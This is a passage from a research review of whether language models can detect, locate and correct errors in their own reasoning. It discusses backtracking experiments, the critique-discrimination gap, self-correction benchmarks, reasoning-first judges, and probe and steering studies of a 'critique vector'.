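The 87 per cent figure is rough because it depends on the share of right answers lost, which was only 3 traces out of 45 (6.67 per cent). The break-even point would be 95 per cent if PaLM 2 had lost one trace and 77 per cent if it had lost six. A model that started above 87 per cent would probably also correct and lose answers at different rates from PaLM 2. Still, a model that is better at a task has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose.

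These results assume that the error locations are always correct, which isn't the case in ordinary use. The researchers simulated less reliable locations and found that, on most tasks, once about 60 to 70 per cent of them were correct, the percentage of wrong answers corrected exceeded the percentage of right answers lost. They also trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, using four tasks for training and the fifth for testing, and repeated this for each task. It beat the prompted large version on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 37.67 per cent, well below the level at which backtracking helped on most tasks.

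### What the true location gives away

Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in self-correction is identifying mistakes, not correcting them. But an annotation such as "Thought 4" indicates both that the trace contains an error and where the error is. A model working alone would have to discover both.

The random condition only partly separates the effect of knowing where the error is from the effect of knowing that one exists, because the random choice could also be "no mistake", which left the trace unchanged. The average trace for shuffled objects had 5.4 steps, so if each option was equally likely, this would happen about one time in six. Excluding those cases, random backtracking corrected about 24 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20. That still leaves a difference of about 20 points that knowing an error exists cannot explain, so the location itself clearly helped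 on this task.

The corrections are less clear evidence of the model's ability to repair an error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the model used to write the first answer. PaLM 2 got a second try at the problem with the first part already done. In the random condition, it often restarted from a point after the error, so the false step stayed in place. Having PaLM 2 also redo each wrong answer from the beginning would have shown how much a second try achieves by itself.

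### Self-correction without feedback

An earlier study gives some idea of how much it helps to know only that an answer is wrong. Several papers had reported that models improved their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of these experiments used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

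With such labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It therefore repaired about 35 per cent of its wrong answers without being told where the errors were. On CommonSenseQA, it repaired about 57 per cent, though that test is multiple-choice, so a label marking an answer wrong also eliminates one of the options. The tasks and models differ from those in the backtracking experiment, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the labels alone evidently helped a great deal.

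Without the labels, the gains disappeared. Huang and colleagues had each model answer, review its answer, and use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 36.5. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer and lost only about a point, but when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one than corrected a wrong one. Rewording the review request did not help.

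The researchers' explanation was that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". This places the obstacle before the step of locating an error, when the model has to judge whether there is one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will look for errors in both.

Huang and colleagues also showed that repeated attempts can raise accuracy without any critique. Taking the most common of nine GPT-3.5 answers to each GSM8K question raised accuracy from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent. Three copies of the model that debated one another's answers, also producing nine responses in total, reached 83.0 per cent. A gain after "correction" therefore doesn't show that the model found an error unless the experiment accounts for the extra attempts. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that many papers lacked the experiments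 needed to answer their own questions, and that self-correction was effective in tasks with reliable external feedback.

### Finding the error once the verdict is known

The backtracking experiment left open whether a model can locate its own error when told that there is one. Samanta and colleagues tested this on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its solution one complete thought at a time. If the answer did not match the answer key, the model named the first faulty thought, and a program restarted the solution from just before that thought.

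This worked fairly well, especially in the larger models. The opening part of the solution that was kept had no errors in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 45 per cent when the models had written ordinary continuous reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage. An error-free opening also made a correct second answer two to four times as likely. These results support Tyen and colleagues' claim that knowing where an error is helps models correct it, but they also suggest that models can find errors better than Tyen and colleagues concluded.

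However, the success rate overstates how often the models found the first error, because naming an earlier thought also left an error-free beginning and counted as a success. The reference locations came from three other models, which all agreed on the step only 51 per cent of the time. Samanta and colleagues attribute the improvement to the division into thoughts, but the traces in BIG-Bench Mistake were also divided into separately written, numbered steps. The newer models, the looser scoring and the oracle's verdict may account for more of the difference.

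When the researchers removed the oracle and had the models judge their own answers, the models flagged 68 per cent of wrong answers but also a third of right ones. The procedure made 10.9 per cent of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2 per cent of the initially wrong ones. By the break-even formula, it would help only a model with a starting accuracy below about 36 per cent. Asking for nine verdicts and acting only if all nine were negative reduced both the new errors and the corrections, but left the break-even point almost unchanged.

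A rule for discarding doubtful corrections did help. Sometimes a model rejected an answer and then could not name a faulty thought. Runs that ended this way made 51 per cent of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 2 per cent of the initially wrong ones. The researchers restored the original answer after these runs and when the model ran out of attempts, which made the overall effect positive. A model's failure to find an error was therefore some evidence that it had been wrong to reject the answer.

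In a smaller experiment, the model itself supplied the location of the error. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong solutions to GSM8K problems from three models and asked each to correct its own, with and without a hint based on the model's own guess at the faulty step. Two of the models did worse with a poor hint than with none. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 solutions without the hint and 26 with it, and Claude 3 Haiku went from 43 of 148 to 19. Li states in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 of 30, which is too few to show much either way.

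Li also found that Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 43 when asked to check its work. In many cases it must have reached the right answer by working through the problem again. A model can evidently correct an error without being able to find it, so a high correction rate does not show that the model understood the error and only needed to be told where it was. Because the experiment included only wrong solutions, it does not show how many right answers the same request would have made wrong.

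### Finding the error with the solution at hand

If finding the error is itself difficult, it should stay difficult even when the model knows the solution is wrong and has a correct one to compare it with. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* by asking models to name the first wrong step in two sets of flawed solutions. One set contains 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems, and the other contains 2,077 attempts at harder ones, with more than twice as many steps on average.

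GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the exact step containing the error in 54.49 per cent of the easier solutions without the reference solution and 63.57 per cent with it. On the harder set, the reference raised its score from 39.29 to 43.72 per cent. A Google model built for teaching had the best results with the reference, scoring 64.07 per cent on the easier set and 49.69 per cent on the harder one. These scores are far above chance (about 18 and 10 per cent), so "cannot spot" overstates the result. But even the best model, given the reference, missed the exact step in more than a third of the easier problems and about half of the harder ones.

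One reason is that a reference solution often takes a different route from the student's. In one example, the reference has three steps and the student's attempt has six, starting with an unknown *x* that the reference never uses. The two share no intermediate result until the fourth step. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first use the reference to rewrite the student's attempt, keeping the student's method but reaching the right answer. The model then looked for the error by comparing the attempt with this corrected version. GPT-4o improved to 49.40 per cent on the harder set. Llama3-70B gained more, rising from 49.50 to 61.28 per cent on the easier one.

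Here correction came first and made finding the error easier, the reverse of the order in backtracking. But correcting first can also lower a model's score. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving mathematical problems, sometimes left the student's first error in the corrected version and added contradictory steps later so that the final answer matched the reference. Its score on the easier set fell from 45.01 per cent with no reference to 19.10 per cent with its own corrections. In the study's example, the model could solve the problem correctly by itself, including the step where the student went wrong.

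More broadly, a model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the error in a student's attempt. The kind of error mattered more. If the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to name a step well after the real mistake, perhaps because each line that follows from a misreading can look correct by itself. If a quantity was missing or unnecessary, they tended to name a step slightly too early.

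Srivatsa and colleagues thus support the second explanation better than the backtracking experiment does, because their models did not have to discover that an error existed or to solve the problem. They did not test the long-reasoning models that have since become standard, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for a near miss.

### The same error in someone else's words

Models may fail to correct some errors because they never start looking for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In a simple example, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. A model that corrects this error when the user makes it has the knowledge it needs to correct itself.

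Tsui's measure, the "blind spot", is the proportion by which accuracy drops when an error appears in the model's own reply rather than in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's message and in 28 when it is in the model's reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without long-reasoning training, and 62.8 per cent on tasks outside mathematics, including some from BIG-Bench Mistake.

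Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 per cent. The word gives no information about where the error is or even that there is one. So the models could find and correct these planted errors once something prompted them to check. Reasoning models, whose training contains many examples of this kind of rechecking, had little or no blind spot.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, an error in the model's own reply can come at the end of an answer that looks complete, so the model may just stop, whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about the error's position in the conversation, not about who wrote it. Second, and more importantly, the errors were planted, and some were trivial. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected as the user's, the models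 caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The rest may have been too hard for the models, or the models may have failed to notice them in either position.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, used a similar method and reached a more favourable conclusion. They inserted errors into the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment, even without long-reasoning training. The two results differ partly in emphasis, since a blind spot of 64.5 per cent means that models still made about a third of the corrections. Both make it hard to argue that models generally cannot find errors in their own work.

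### Noticing flaws in a request

Recent models show a similar failure to check when they make recommendations. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as assistants that recommend films, books, news, products or local businesses. Each of the 4,623 requests had a flawed premise. In one, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the assistant's data do not include type size. The models had to notice the problem and raise it without being asked to look for flaws.

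On average, the models noticed the problem in 51.5 per cent of flawed requests, and the best model noticed it in 60.0 per cent. When they noticed a problem, they usually identified its cause. The average location score after detection was 0.84 out of 1, and nine of the models scored between 0.88 and 0.92. Caution about false alarms may explain some of the misses, since the models objected to only 0.55 per cent of sound requests in a smaller comparison. They did worst on requests that left out something necessary, noticing the problem in only 10 per cent of them.

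Chen and colleagues conclude that detection is the main bottleneck, which would mean that models struggle more to notice a flaw than to locate it. But the result does not carry over directly to errors in answers. A request is short and contains one planted flaw, while a solution may have dozens of steps, any of which could be the first to go wrong. On Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, models that correctly flagged one as flawed usually named the wrong step. A missing preference also gives a model no false statement to point to. The score of 0.84 covers only the requests in which the model noticed a problem, and a model that objects without being asked has usually said what it objects to. It is unknown how well the models could have located the flaws they missed.

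## The case that the gaps come from the task and the measurement

In the first two explanations, the gaps are facts about what models can do. According to the third, more sceptical explanation, an ability can look strong or weak depending on the task, what counts as success, and how much help the model gets with each ability. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the experiment behind the first explanation, where the CD gap was negative on some tasks.

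### Where critiques did better than verdicts

Saunders and colleagues found negative CD gaps on addition and on the RACE reading questions, meaning that they selected better answers using the model's critiques (C) than using its verdicts (D). An appendix also lists alphabetical sorting, but it refers back to the results section, which names only the other two tasks. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so sorting is a less certain case. A shortage of training data for verdicts is unlikely to have caused the negative gaps, since the models for these artificial tasks learned from 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques.

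The researchers attributed the gap to the program's check of each critique, which lets the critic, but not the discriminator, try out uncertain guesses. They called this the search effect.

In one addition problem, the model gave 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050. The correct critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Suppose a model identifies a possible error in one digit of each of two answers, with equal confidence. Only one answer is wrong, and the model's critique of that answer is correct 30 per cent of the time. The discriminator scores both answers the same, so it chooses at random and keeps the right one half the time. The critic states both possible errors, and the program accepts the critique of the wrong answer whenever it is correct. Otherwise the choice is random, so choosing by critique keeps the right answer in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65 per cent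 of such pairs. The model has the same information in both cases, so the improvement comes from the program.

On RACE, even a critic that guesses blindly gains from the check. A valid critique must name a question that the model answered wrongly and give the right option. If the answer covers two questions with four options each and gets one wrong, a blind guess picks the right question half the time and the right option a third of the time. One guess in six is therefore valid, which is enough to keep the right answer in about 58 per cent of pairs. For a seven-digit sum with one wrong digit, only one blind guess in 63 is valid, so the negative gap on addition must have come from something other than blind guessing, such as better-informed guesses.

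Saunders and colleagues expected the search effect to become small in larger models, because checking a critique is much simpler than finding one. They also called the effect a real advantage of having a person in the loop. If a supervisor can check critiques easily, a critic that guesses well is useful whether or not it can identify which guesses are right. The effect is a problem only for someone using the CD gap to measure the model's knowledge.

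### Removing the check

C_m is a variant of C designed to be more like D. It replaces the person or program with the model's own helpfulness score, so the critic must recognise a good critique as well as produce one.

C_m, which removes the human check, scored about the same as C on summaries. If the check had given the critic a large advantage, removing it should have lowered the score. The results are noisy, but they suggest the check helped the critic little on that task.

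Testing on addition and RACE would have been more informative. Saunders and colleagues suspected that C_m would fall below D there, which would have confirmed their diagnosis, but they did not investigate. They had not trained the models for the artificial tasks to judge whether critiques were helpful. The search effect is therefore a plausible but untested explanation for the negative gaps on these tasks.

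### Why raw scores mislead

Best-of-N at least puts verdicts and critiques on one scale. Many other comparisons set verdict accuracy beside error-location accuracy, even though guessing produces different scores on the two tasks. A model that guesses will be right half the time on a two-way verdict, but only one time in eleven when choosing among eleven steps.

A common correction measures how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

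$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of two-way verdicts right and picks the correct step out of eleven 40 per cent of the time. Its raw accuracy is higher for verdicts, but its score corrected for guessing is higher for locations, at (0.40 − 0.091) / 0.909 = 0.34 compared with (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20 for verdicts. If the model can identify the answer in some cases and guesses at random in the others, the corrected score is the share of answers it can identify. For example, a model that can identify 20 per cent of the verdicts and guesses the other 80 per cent will, on average, get 20 + 40 = 60 per cent right.

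The correction depends on choosing the right level of chance. For verdicts on the traces that Tyen and colleagues collected, that level is 85 per cent rather than 50, because a critic that always answers "wrong" is right 85 per cent of the time. First errors may also cluster at certain steps, in which case a critic that always names the most common step would be right more than one time in eleven. The correction aligns the bottom and top of the two scales, but it doesn't make the tasks equally hard in between, where a near miss on the location earns nothing.

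Free-text critiques and corrections often have no clear chance level, so comparing the percentage of errors found with the percentage corrected can't show that models are better at correcting errors than finding them. Backtracking avoids this problem by comparing corrections that start from the error's true location with corrections that start from a random one.

### How both findings can be true

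The two original findings seem to conflict on detection, but they come from different tests. Saunders and colleagues, who found that models detect flaws better than they explain them, asked which of two answers to the same question was worse and compared the result with what critiques could achieve. Tyen and colleagues, who found that models are bad at finding errors, asked for the exact step at which a trace first went wrong, or a statement that it never did.

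One model could produce both results. Suppose it ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 70 per cent of pairs, names a valid flaw in 20 per cent of wrong answers, and names the exact faulty step in 30 per cent of flawed traces. In the first experiment, its critiques would pick the right answer in 60 per cent of pairs, 20 per cent by naming a valid flaw and 40 per cent by guessing correctly on half of the rest. That is below its 70 per cent ranking accuracy, so the CD gap would be positive. In the second, it would fail to name the faulty step in 70 per cent of flawed traces, and a researcher could fairly report that it struggles to find errors.

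The first finding doesn't imply that detection was good, because a discriminator that is right in 55 per cent of pairs would still beat a critic that names a valid flaw in only 5 per cent of wrong answers. The models' training also differed. The 2022 discriminators were trained on tens of thousands of labelled verdicts, whereas the researchers in the second study mostly prompted general-purpose models with a few examples or instructions. Neither study included the other's test, so their results can't show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from training and how much from scoring.

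### Writing the critique before the verdict

The order of the two tasks also matters. A model that answers "Yes" or "No" at once must reach its verdict in a single pass through the network. If it writes a critique first, it can work through the answer in steps and draw on them for its verdict. Saunders and colleagues gave this as another reason critiques might do better than verdicts. Their format put the verdict first. They briefly tried a different order on RACE and saw little difference, but later researchers got larger effects by training models to write the critique first.

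In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Google's small Gemma models to judge solutions. One version gave only a score. Another wrote a step-by-step check, then answered whether the solution was correct, and the researchers averaged its probability of "Yes" over 32 separately written checks. In one problem, a customer gets a 20 per cent discount on Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each. The solution counted only $8 for the two together instead of $16. The score-only version gave this solution 0.999, while the version that wrote out its checks worked out the correct $16 and gave it 0.0015.

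With the written checks, best-of-N selection raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent. On two tasks with strings of letters and words, one of them word sorting, the share rose from 5 to 45.3 per cent. These gains reflect the value of having any verifier, since the starting points are the accuracy of unselected answers. On four sets of mathematics questions similar to or harder than the training problems, writing a check before scoring improved on the score-only version by only 0.5 points (from 90.6 to 91.1 per cent in elementary mathematics) to 3.5 points (from 50 to 53.5 in abstract algebra). It also took much more computation, although on college mathematics even a single written check could beat the score-only version.

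Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, applied the idea to reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. Their models wrote a critique of an answer and then gave a score based on it. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, this raised average accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for a 70-billion one. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers, win rates rose by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

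Some of this improvement may come from the training data instead of the order. Ankner and colleagues trained their models to write critiques using examples from a much larger model, which the ordinary reward models never saw. Accuracy also depended on which critiques were used to train the part of the model that gives the score. It fell when that part learned from the larger model's critiques instead of the model's own, presumably because the larger model's critiques differed from the ones it would later receive.

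A cleaner test compares the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the four parts of RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

| Part of RewardBench | 0.6 billion parameters: direct | 0.6 billion: reasoning first | 4 billion parameters: direct | 4 billion: reasoning first |
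|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.97 | 83.03 | 95.11 | 96.09 |
| Hard chat | 44.52 | 46.60 | 60.09 | 78.78 |
| Safety | 47.77 | 48.11 | 84.19 | 87.70 |
| Reasoning | 51.53 | 70.32 | 77.06 | 96.08 |

On hard chat, the larger model's corrected score rises from 0.20 when it gives a verdict directly to 0.58 when it reasons first. A researcher who tested only the direct verdicts would have concluded that the model could hardly tell the two responses apart. The model's reasoning trace may or may not state a flaw, so the result is more about time to reason than about critiques.

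Reasoning first doesn't help everywhere. On safety, the larger model reached 95.34 per cent with a written list of criteria and no reasoning, compared with 87.70 per cent with reasoning and no list. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judging with and without reasoning on three such tests. They found that the gains from reasoning were concentrated in mathematics and coding, and were small or negative on safety and knowledge questions. They concluded from individual cases that reasoning helps when a judge has to verify something step by step, adds little when the better answer is obvious, and does harm when it introduces irrelevant considerations.

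Reasoning can't supply evidence that the text lacks. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), judges predicted which of two machine-learning programs would perform better when run. One general-purpose model was right 52.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 53.1 per cent with it. A judge trained on the results of real runs reached 79.9 per cent.

A bad critique can make a verdict worse. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques written by other models. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5 per cent without critiques, 75.0 with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, and 43.1 with critiques from a weak chat model.

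These results complicate the claim that a model's verdict contains more information than its critique. In mathematics and coding, at least, a model often detects a wrong answer by writing out the check, so a verdict given without that step understates what it can detect. If the 2022 discriminators had been able to write first, D might well have been higher on addition, and the gap there might have been positive. But a verdict that follows a critique already includes it, so the two can't be compared as separate abilities.

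### The right sentence and the wrong verdict

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (August 2026) found nearly the reverse of the original gap. It tested 15 open models on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one sentence. In one pair, the flawed note named *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an illness, and the correct note named *Haemophilus influenzae*. The models read each note separately and had to cite evidence, analyse it and state their confidence before saying whether the note contained an error.

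Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right in less than 25 per cent of pairs, the rate expected from random guessing. The best model did so in 28.0 per cent. In most failures, the model flagged both notes. The most extreme model flagged 94 per cent of the flawed notes but cleared only 7 per cent of the correct ones.

The researchers then examined which sentences the models had cited when they flagged both notes. In 38 per cent of the pairs, the models cited the critical sentence in both notes. On the main English test set, a randomly chosen sentence would match the one with the error 12.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the models. Because the paired notes are nearly identical, a model that picked a sentence at random and cited it in both would also have cited the critical sentence in both 12.6 per cent of the time, so the observed rate is about three times what chance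 would produce.

The models were thus better at finding the right sentence than at judging the note, even though they wrote before they judged. But the study tests only whether a model cites the right sentence, and does not claim that the model understood it. A sentence that names a diagnosis or a microbe stands out in any medical note, and a model might cite it just for that. A model that cites *Haemophilus influenzae* as evidence of an error in the correct note has looked in the right place but invented a flaw, which is not a good critique.

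Part of the failure may also come from the threshold at which the models switch from "No" to "Yes". The study counted only the word that a model wrote. In a best-of-2 test, a model that flagged both notes would still succeed if it gave the flawed one a higher probability of "Yes". Some models went from flagging most notes to passing most of them when the prompt told them to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, so a verdict can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. But at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25 per cent with either wording, so a better prompt of this kind would not have solved the problem. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI reasoning model run for comparison, did much better but still got both notes right in only 42.3 per cent of pairs.

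### Why the positive gaps are harder to explain away

Defenders of the first explanation can accept most of this and still point to the tasks where the gap was positive. The search effect can produce a negative gap but not a positive one. An unlucky random sample can't explain the gap on 3-SAT either, because the critic always gave its most probable critique on that task.

The gap was also positive on summaries, the only realistic task in the experiment, and eight attempts did not seem to close it. Addition and RACE have short answers whose flaws can all be described exactly. A summary can leave out something important, get a fact wrong or be confusing, and a critic that names one real flaw may miss a worse one. Saunders and colleagues therefore expected the CD gap to be harder to close on difficult and realistic tasks.

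However, the reason they gave was that a discriminator might recognise a labeler's style, which would produce a lasting gap even without any unstated knowledge of the flaw. A realistic task also doesn't guarantee a positive gap. The medical notes are at least as close to real use as the summaries, and on the notes the models were better at choosing evidence than at reaching verdicts.

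## Whether a correct verdict shows that the model knows the flaw

A discriminator that recognises a labeler's style can give correct verdicts without finding any flaws. So a correct verdict without a correct critique has at least three possible explanations. The model may represent the particular flaw in its activations but leave it out of the critique. It may respond to a cue (a feature of the answer that tends to accompany flaws but isn't one), or it may have guessed.

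### Telling knowledge from cues and guesses

Luck can account for a large share of correct verdicts. By the correction for guessing in the previous section, a discriminator that picks the worse of two answers in 70 of 100 pairs may have had information about only 40 of them. If so, the other 30 correct verdicts, or 43 per cent, were lucky guesses, which would explain why the critic couldn't name the flaw in those cases. Guessing can't produce a lasting CD gap, because it doesn't raise the average score above chance, but it does make any single correct verdict weak evidence that the model knows the flaw.

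A cue does raise the average. Saunders and colleagues suggested writing style as a cue, but in their main comparison the model itself wrote the summaries. Style could work as a cue there only if the model imitated different labelers in different samples. That is possible, since the model had learned from the labelers' summaries, but the researchers didn't test it.

A researcher can separate a flaw from a cue by changing one and keeping the other. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an answer the model has correctly called flawed, with writing style as the cue.

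| Explanation | Flaw repaired, style kept | Flaw kept, style changed | Reading the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the flaw | Verdict changes to "sound" | Verdict stays "flawed" | Reveals what the flaw is |
| The model responds to the style | Verdict stays "flawed" | Verdict may change | Reveals the style, not the flaw |
| The model guesses | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Reveals neither |

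The paired medical notes in the previous section amount to the first of these tests. The model that flagged nearly all the flawed notes also flagged nearly all the correct ones, so its verdicts hardly depended on whether a note contained an error.

A model could pass both editing tests without knowing what the flaw is, if it detects only that something in a sentence is unusual. Researchers would have better evidence if they could recover details of the flaw from the model's activations, such as which step is wrong or what the right value is. Even then, the model might not use that information to reach its verdict. To find out, researchers would have to alter the information inside the model and see whether the verdict changes.

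### Correct answers after a planted error

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) offers striking evidence that a model can know about a flaw without stating it. A reasoning model writes a trace and then a separate final answer. For each question, the researchers had GPT-5 write the start of a trace, ending right after an arithmetic error, and then had the tested model continue from there.

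In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening of the trace adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The model continued from this error, subtracted 6 from 16, and ended the trace with $20. Its final answer then added 3 and 4 correctly and arrived at $18, without mentioning the error in the trace.

A small verifier model compared each trace's conclusion and final answer with the answer key. The researchers tested three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, these models recovered silently, giving the right final answer after a wrong trace, in 55 to 77 per cent of cases, and corrected the error openly in the trace in under 6 per cent. On MATH500, a harder set, they recovered silently in 41 to 58 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in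 42.7 per cent of the GSM8K cases and 81.9 per cent of the MATH500 cases, and recovered silently in only 20.1 per cent of the GSM8K cases.

The researchers explain this by proposing that the models detect the error without saying so and correct it after the trace ends, which they call a hidden critique ability. They also considered that the models might instead have memorised the answers to these public questions, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K cases in which a wrong trace led to a right answer under several variations.

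| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8 billion | R1, 14 billion | R1, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, trace continued | 20.1 | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| New problems with changed numbers | 48.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Question hidden | 12.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2 | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| Trace ends right after the error | 80.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
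| "Wait" added once | 3.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |

The new problems are a good check on whether the models recover by recalling memorised answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question with different names and numbers. In one, Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges and the answer changed from 18 to 16. The models can't have memorised the new answers, yet the two larger R1 models recovered about as often as on the original questions, and the other two models recovered more often.

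### Correcting the error or solving the problem again

The controls meant to rule out the model solving the problem again are much weaker. The study hid the question so that the model would have only the faulty trace, but in the study's example, the trace still mentions the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the price of $2. The model's final answer lists these quantities and redoes every calculation. The model clearly used the trace, but it could have taken the quantities from it and redone the sums without noticing that one of the trace's sums was wrong.

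Making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" doesn't prevent this either. In the study's example, the model writes those words and then works through the whole problem again, starting from the number of eggs. But the recovery rate fell in every model, by about 11 to 24 percentage points in the R1 models, which suggests that at least some of the original recoveries depended on the model being free to depart from its trace.

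When the trace ended right after the error, almost all the work remained for the final answer, and the models got the right result in 67 to 81 per cent of cases. They can therefore solve most of these problems in the final answer with little help from a trace. The experiment does not show that they do anything different when the faulty trace is longer.

A better test would check which steps the model recomputes. A model that detects the error might keep the correct intermediate results and recompute only the wrong one and those that depend on it, while a model that routinely solves the problem again will recompute everything, even when the trace has no error. In the Janet example, the model recomputed everything, and its final answer after an ordinary, correct trace also went through every step.

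The most important limit is that the models rarely recovered from errors they made themselves. On ordinary GSM8K questions, the R1 model with 8 billion parameters reached a right answer despite a wrong trace in 1.9 per cent of runs, and every other model did so in less than 1 per cent. On MATH500, no model did so in more than 0.4 per cent. The study gives these figures as shares of all runs, most of which had no error to recover from. Among wrong traces alone, the models recovered in 5 to 11 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 0 to 9 per cent on MATH500, which is still far below the R1 models' rates after planted errors.

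If the models reached their verdicts by solving the problem again, that would easily explain this difference. The researchers planted errors in all the questions, and the models could solve 84 to 96 per cent of the GSM8K ones unaided, so a fresh attempt usually succeeded. A model's own errors come mostly from questions it finds hard, where a fresh attempt would often fail too. The difference doesn't disprove silent detection, since a model's own errors may also be harder to detect than a planted one like 3 + 4 = 6. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that models have critiques of their own natural mistakes that they don't state.

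### The critique vector

The researchers also looked for the supposed ability in the models' activations. For each of 1,000 GSM8K questions, they compared two runs with the right final answer, one with a correct trace and one with a planted error in the trace. They averaged the activations over the words of each final answer and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of run apart.

The probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen run of one kind higher than a randomly chosen run of the other, was at least 0.998 on GSM8K and at least 0.996 on MATH500, where 0.5 is chance. But only one kind of run followed a trace with an error, so the probe may have detected the corrupted trace rather than recovery.

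To check this, the researchers applied the probe to runs where the model failed to recover. It labelled 64 to 68 per cent of them "recovered", compared with about 99 per cent of the runs that had recovered. The researchers regarded the lower figures as close to the 50 per cent expected from a random classifier. But a probe that detected only recovery should have labelled few of the failed runs "recovered", so the result suggests that the probe responded partly to the corrupted trace.

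A new probe, trained to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K and between 0.86 and 0.96 on MATH500. All of these runs had a planted error, so the corrupted trace can't be the whole explanation. But the recovered runs also had right final answers and the others had wrong ones, and the activations came from the text of those answers. The probe could have picked up that an answer of $18 contradicts a trace that ends in $20. The result therefore doesn't show that the model detected the error before it wrote the new answer.

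Steering provides stronger evidence, because it changes the activations and measures what happens. The researchers computed a "critique vector" *v* for each layer by subtracting the average activations of the ordinary runs from those of the recovered ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(h_{\text{planted}}(q) - h_{\text{ordinary}}(q)\right)$$

Here *h* stands for the averaged activations on question *q*, and *n* is 1,000. When they translated this vector into the words it makes more likely, the top results included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B and "Wait", "but" and "however" for the largest R1 model. They then added the vector to the activations of one layer as the model worked, multiplied by a coefficient α:

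$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α moves the activations towards those of the recovered runs, and a negative α moves them away. The researchers tested this on ProcessBench and BIG-Bench Mistake, where a model has to name the faulty step. With α = 1, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points on ProcessBench and by 1.3 to 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. With α = −1, it fell for every model on both tests. Using the vector for the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects.

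In one arithmetic problem, a solution gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. The largest R1 model accepted this twice without steering. With steering, it wrote "hold on", worked out that the sum was 29, and rejected the step.

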